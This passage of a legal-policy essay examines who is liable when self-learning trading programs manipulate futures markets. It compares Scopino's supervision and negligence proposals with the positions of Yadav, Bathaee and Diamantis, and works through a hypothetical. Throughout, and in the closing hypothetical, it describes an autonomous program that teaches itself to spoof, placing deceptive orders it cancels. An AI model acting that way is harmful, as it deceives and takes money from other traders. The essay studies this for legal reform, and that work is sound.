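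The rule's generality is also a weakness, because Regulation 166.3 does not specify which tests a firm should run on a self-learning program. Courts have held that injured traders cannot sue under it. Scopino adds that a supervision charge may seem too mild for conduct that would count as manipulation if a human had intended it. The penalties can still be substantial, as FXCM's was.

Scopino proposes a CFTC rule requiring registrants that use an ATS to have specific policies and procedures, and requiring their staff to prevent trading that mimics spoofing, wash trading or banging the close, regardless of anyone's state of mind. Alternatively, the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, could issue guidance, as it had for foreign-exchange platforms when it said that slippage should favour customers as often as it hurts them. Guidance would be easier to update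 than a CFTC rule and would leave Regulation 166.3 flexible. Scopino also suggests special registration categories for ATS users, such as "ATS floor traders".

### Regulation after the article

In September 2013, before the article appeared, the CFTC asked for public comment on possible rules for automated trading. In November 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). Some firms that traded by algorithm through a direct connection to an exchange would have had to register. Firms covered by the proposal would also have had to limit their orders, test and monitor their programs, and train the responsible staff. The most disputed part would have let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect a firm's source code without a subpoena.

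A revised proposal in November 2016 covered only firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day. It also required a subpoena or the commissioners' approval before the CFTC could demand source code. The agency adopted neither version and withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020.

In December 2020 the CFTC instead adopted risk principles that bind exchanges, not trading firms. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, apply pre-trade risk controls to electronic orders, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. These controls could stop a program that floods the market with orders, but they are less suited to stopping one that spoofs quietly for six weeks. The principles also do not create the explicit duty to supervise ATS staff that Scopino proposed.

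The CFTC kept using Regulation 166.3 against firms with faulty systems. On 20 April 2020, the price of a crude oil future fell to minus $37.63 a barrel. Interactive Brokers' software could not display negative prices or accept orders at those prices, and its customers lost money. The CFTC (2021) found that the broker had not prepared for negative prices despite being on notice that they were possible. It imposed a $1.75 million penalty and $82.57 million in restitution, which the firm had already paid to its customers. The case helps Scopino's argument because the CFTC faulted the firm for not preparing for an event it had only been warned about.

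In 2023, the broker Advantage Futures settled a case over its surveillance for spoofing and other disruptive trading. FIA recounts that Advantage had promised in its procedures to monitor customers' orders electronically, but for about two and a half years it did not send its surveillance vendor data from several exchanges. Between July 2018 and June 2022, more than 12.8 million contracts, or 1.5% of its volume, went unchecked. FIA's presenters asked whether a broker could be liable for breaking procedures that went further than the rule required. They advised firms to consider limiting their written procedures to what regulators and exchanges require. If firms follow that advice, strict enforcement could reduce the voluntary checks on their programs.

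On 5 December 2024 CFTC staff issued an advisory reminding exchanges, clearing houses and registrants that their existing obligations apply when they use artificial intelligence. The advisory created no new requirements, but on Scopino's theory it could still matter in a supervision case, because a reasonably prudent registrant would have read it. The text of Regulation 166.3 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 166.3 Supervision* (2025), current to April of that year, dates from 1983 and does not mention automated trading.

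## How other scholars have used the article and what they propose instead

In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt, accepts much of Scopino's account of the intent problem but seeks a different remedy. Yadav cites the article for the strict-liability rules that punish technical breaches in futures markets, for examples of manipulation, and for the difficulty of proving it. In another footnote, Yadav credits Scopino with the point that a highly intelligent program may do things its trader never intended, and with asking whom to blame when many such programs act independently. None of these citations concerns Regulation 166.3. Barr and colleagues also cite the article for the intent problem in a 2021 draft, *Reinforcement Learning, Algorithms, & Manipulation Law*.

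The supervision rule is not Scopino's only answer either. The last pages of his article and their footnotes contain two more radical proposals.

### A negligence offence and private lawsuits

Scopino suggests that if a supervision charge seems too mild, the CFTC could write rules that let it charge manipulation or prearranged trading without proving a guilty mind whenever an ATS directed the trading. The rules might require proof of negligence instead. He thinks they would be most justified for practices that the CFTC finds disrupt markets or distort prices even when nobody intends it. The plan builds on his proposal for special registration categories, which would let the CFTC make "ATS registrants" liable for specific practices.

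Scopino's precedent for a rule against negligent spoofing is section 4o(1)(B) of the CEA, the fraud ban under which commodity trading advisors and fund operators can be liable for carelessness. The comparison is imperfect because advisors and fund operators have clients who rely on them, while the victims of a spoofing program are strangers on the other side of the market. Congress also wrote section 4o(1)(B) itself, whereas Scopino would have the CFTC act first. Since the CEA defines spoofing by the intent to cancel, a firm could argue that the CFTC's rule rewrote the statute. Scopino allows for this by adding that Congress could amend the CEA if a rule was not enough.

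The new offence would cover some people whom the supervision rule does not. For example, a registered trader who works alone and runs a self-learning program has no employees to supervise, but could still be negligent in running it. But the offence would be harder to prove than a supervision charge in one respect, because the CFTC would have to show that the program had engaged in the forbidden practice.

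Scopino's other proposal, in a footnote, is that Congress could let injured traders sue registrants that fail to supervise the staff who monitor an ATS. Victims could then seek compensation regardless of the CFTC's priorities. However, few might sue. Investors can already sue over manipulation in securities markets, but Yadav reports that the number who do is "vanishingly small". About 95% of securities class actions concern misstatements in companies' financial statements.

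Private suits could also produce very large awards, because investors' losses from a fraud may far exceed the defendant's gain. Losses could also far exceed the gain if a program's false orders moved a widely used price. A firm might accept the risk of such awards for deliberate fraud, which it can avoid committing, but be less willing to accept it for a careless mistake in testing software.

### Why Yadav finds every standard inadequate

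Yadav sorts the law of market abuse into intent, negligence and strict liability, and argues that all three work badly in automated markets. Programmers have to decide in advance how a program will respond to conditions they cannot fully predict. A simple program will earn little and work only over very short periods, but a sophisticated one has more ways to misread the market. Any firm that wants to make money this way therefore cannot avoid some error.

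Errors also spread, because fast traders quickly bring prices on different exchanges into line, so a false price on one soon affects the others, and because many programs respond to the same news in similar ways. On 1 August 2012, the stock-trading firm Knight Capital meant to send 212 customer orders to the New York Stock Exchange, but its software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost about $460 million.

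A law that requires intent excuses accidents of this kind. Yadav adds a less obvious problem: disruption can be the most efficient way to carry out a lawful strategy. A program that wants the best place in the queue of orders may benefit from sending thousands and cancelling nearly all of them. In 2014 regulators examined an algorithm at Citadel Securities that had sent exchanges bursts of 10,000 orders a second, none of which led to a trade. In one case it sent 65,000 orders for shares in a casino company, Penn National Gaming, in under a minute and cancelled every one. Citadel said the orders were a mistake, and the regulators accepted this, though some commentators did not. Nobody claimed that the program had taught itself the tactic, but the case suggests that a firm can successfully plead accident even when its trading looks abusive.

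The defence may be even easier when the firm has a commercial reason for trading. Yadav reads a federal court decision in New York, *SEC v. Masri*, as holding that otherwise legal heavy trading near the close is manipulation only if the trader had no other purpose than to manipulate. On that reading, a firm whose program bought at the close partly as an investment would not be liable under the main securities fraud rule, even if someone there had also hoped to move the price.

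Yadav does think that automation makes familiar abuses such as spoofing easier to detect, because every order leaves a record.

Negligence comes closest to Scopino's own remedy. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Market Access Rule requires brokers that connect investors to exchanges to maintain systems reasonably designed to control their risks. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under the rule, partly because employees had not acted on emails warning of the defect. Yadav objects to relying on rules like this because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if it causes enormous losses, and because investigations are slow. The SEC needed more than 14 months to establish its case against Knight, even though the failure had been obvious to the whole market and a whistleblower reportedly helped.

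Strict liability would be cheaper to enforce. But Yadav argues that if some error is unavoidable, nearly every firm will break the law at some point, and the choice of whom to punish may become arbitrary. A firm may also be unable to pay for all the harm it causes.

Yadav nevertheless reads one existing provision of the CEA as imposing strict liability for unlawful orders that make a reported price untrue. If the provision covered accidental distortion, the gap Scopino is trying to fill would be smaller. But as Yadav describes it, the orders must already be unlawful, and the CFTC order Yadav cites in support is against Gelber Group, which had commissioned software to match two traders' orders. Scopino notes that the CFTC has used the same provision against spoofing, but he does not treat it as a solution to the problem of self-learning programs.

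### How much care the law should demand

An invented example illustrates the choice between negligence and strict liability. Suppose a firm's program has a 10% chance each year of causing other traders $2 million in losses, and a $50,000 annual test would reduce that chance to 2%. Because the test would prevent $160,000 in expected losses each year, a firm that skips it is negligent under the economic account that Yadav takes from the judge and scholar Richard Posner.

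Under a negligence rule, the firm owes nothing if it runs the test and the accident happens anyway. Other traders bear the remaining risk, an expected loss of $40,000 a year. Strict liability would put that cost on the firm, which would switch the program off if it earned only $30,000 a year after the cost of the test.

Whether that is a good result depends on how the program affects everyone else. Many fast traders make money by offering to buy from anyone who wants to sell and sell to anyone who wants to buy. According to a study that Yadav cites, the gap between buying and selling prices fell by almost half on one exchange after a major high-frequency firm began trading there. The firm keeps only part of that benefit, so strict liability could drive out a program that did more good than harm.

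Strict liability also deters less when a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes. If the remaining risk were a 2% chance each year of a $200 million loss, the expected harm would be $4 million a year. A firm with $5 million in capital could lose only its capital, so its own expected cost would be at most $100,000 a year. This limit is the strongest part of Yadav's case because it affects every rule that relies on making the trading firm pay, including Scopino's negligence offence. It matters less for a program that quietly takes a few thousand dollars from each of many traders, since the firm could usually afford to repay them.

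### Putting more of the burden on exchanges

Yadav therefore proposes that exchanges contribute to the losses from algorithmic mishaps when the responsible trader cannot cover them. An exchange sees orders before any regulator does, and it can discipline a firm or halt trading. But it also earns fees from the firms it polices and may not want the embarrassment of a halt. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange noticed Navinder Sarao's suspicious orders before the "flash crash" of May 2010, a sudden fall and recovery in US share prices, and commentators criticised it for failing to discipline him. An exchange that had to share the losses would have more reason to act.

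The proposal suits self-learning programs because it does not depend on anyone's state of mind. However, honest traders would probably bear part of the cost, because an exchange could raise its fees to cover the risk. The proposal also gives an exchange the strongest incentive to prevent large losses at firms that might fail. The exchange would have less incentive to stop small-scale spoofing by a well-funded firm's program, which would pose little financial danger to it.

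Yadav also suggests slowing trading down, perhaps by fractions of a second, to give exchanges more time to check information and contain errors. This could limit a chain reaction between programs, but it might do little to stop spoofing. As Yadav notes, Sarao was not a high-frequency trader and used slower, off-the-shelf algorithms.

The burden could also fall on brokers. Scopino cites Newedge, a New York broker that securities self-regulators fined a record amount in 2013. For nearly four years, it had failed to stop clients who used computers to manipulate stock prices, despite warnings from its own employees, a consultant, exchanges and regulators. A broker can cut off a client more easily than a regulator can investigate one, but it sees only the orders that pass through its own systems, while an exchange can see how the rest of its market responds.

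In *The New Market Manipulation* (2017), Tom Lin also looks beyond the individual wrongdoer, recommending better conduct by market intermediaries, stronger cybersecurity and simpler investment strategies for ordinary investors. These measures might make manipulation less damaging, but they would not settle who is responsible when a program learns to manipulate the market on its own.

### Whose intent should count

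Other scholars would keep intent as part of the law but change how courts find it. Gina-Gail Fletcher argues in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021) that change is needed because deterrence depends on a reasonable certainty of punishment, which the law cannot offer if it requires a state of mind that a program legally cannot have.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), Yavar Bathaee proposes that courts apply tests of intent on a sliding scale. They would use the usual tests when people supervised a program closely or could see how it reached its decisions, and relax them when a firm let a program act on its own or could not explain the program's actions. Bathaee prefers this to strict liability for all artificial intelligence. Firms would have a reason to choose programs they could understand, and firms that did so would keep the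 full protection of existing law.

Placing a particular program on the scale is difficult. Engineers may be able to explain how a program updates its strategy but not predict the strategy it will adopt next month. A court would have to decide whether such a program counts as transparent. Firms would want to know before they started trading, and the CFTC could help by issuing guidance, much as Scopino suggests for supervision.

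Mihailis Diamantis goes further in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), arguing that the law should sometimes treat a company as intending what its automated systems decide. Otherwise, a company could reduce its liability by handing employees' decisions to software. Diamantis applies to companies an argument from philosophy that a person's mind can include outside aids to thought, such as a notebook that serves as memory. Scopino starts from the opposite position, that a company's guilty mind has to come from its people.

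Diamantis's approach has the advantage of treating a machine that spoofs as a spoofer, without having to describe the offence as a failure of supervision. A court would still have to decide what the program intended. Cancelled orders alone could not settle this, so the court would need fuller trading evidence of the kind used against Coscia. Even then, the program might have learned only that placing and cancelling orders in a certain sequence was profitable. With human traders, courts have never had to decide whether that amounts to an intent to cancel before execution.

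### One program under different rules

Suppose a company with $5 million in capital trades oil futures with its own money and is registered in one of Scopino's proposed ATS categories. Its self-learning program starts placing large offers that it nearly always cancels, and earns $200,000 in a month from traders who think the offers are real. One afternoon the false offers cause other programs to sell, and traders lose $30 million before the price recovers. Nobody at the company intended this or knew about it.

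In one version of the story, the staff were careless and had never checked how often the large orders filled. In the other, they had tested the program in a realistic simulation and used the best surveillance available, which missed the pattern.

| Rule | Careless staff | Careful staff |
|---|---|---|
| Existing spoofing offence | Not liable | Not liable |
| Regulation 166.3 | Liable for poor supervision | Not liable |
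| Scopino's negligence offence | Liable for the trading itself | Not liable |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable |
| Diamantis's extended corporate mind | Liable if the program's conduct amounts to intent | Liable if the program's conduct amounts to intent |

Bathaee's scale needs more facts to give a definite result. The program acted with little human direction, so a court would require less proof of intent than usual, but the careful company could argue that its testing and surveillance amounted to close supervision.

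Under Scopino's two remedies, the same companies would be liable, but for different wrongs, which could affect their reputations and the size of the penalty. The larger disagreement is over a careful company, which Scopino would not hold liable but Diamantis could hold liable for spoofing, even though its staff behaved better than those of most competitors. A judge might reasonably consider their care when setting the penalty.

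None of these rules would fully compensate the other traders. Even under strict liability, the company could pay no more than about $5 million, leaving $25 million unpaid. If the exchange had to contribute half the shortfall, the victims would receive another $12.5 million. Yadav's proposal is easiest to apply when the company is already liable and cannot pay. If the careful company owed nothing under a negligence rule, there would be no unpaid debt for the exchange to share, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the exchange should contribute anyway.

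Any attempt to recover the $30 million would also raise the question of whether the oil company's program caused the fall. After the flash crash, the CFTC and the SEC first blamed a mutual fund's program that had sold 75,000 stock-index futures. In 2015 the Justice Department accused Sarao of contributing, alleging that his false orders had made up about 29% of all sell orders in that market that day. Several economists doubted that he could have caused the crash. The oil company's lawyers could make a similar argument and blame the programs that sold in response. That argument would help them less in a supervision case, because the CFTC could penalise the company for poor controls without proving that its program had caused the fall.
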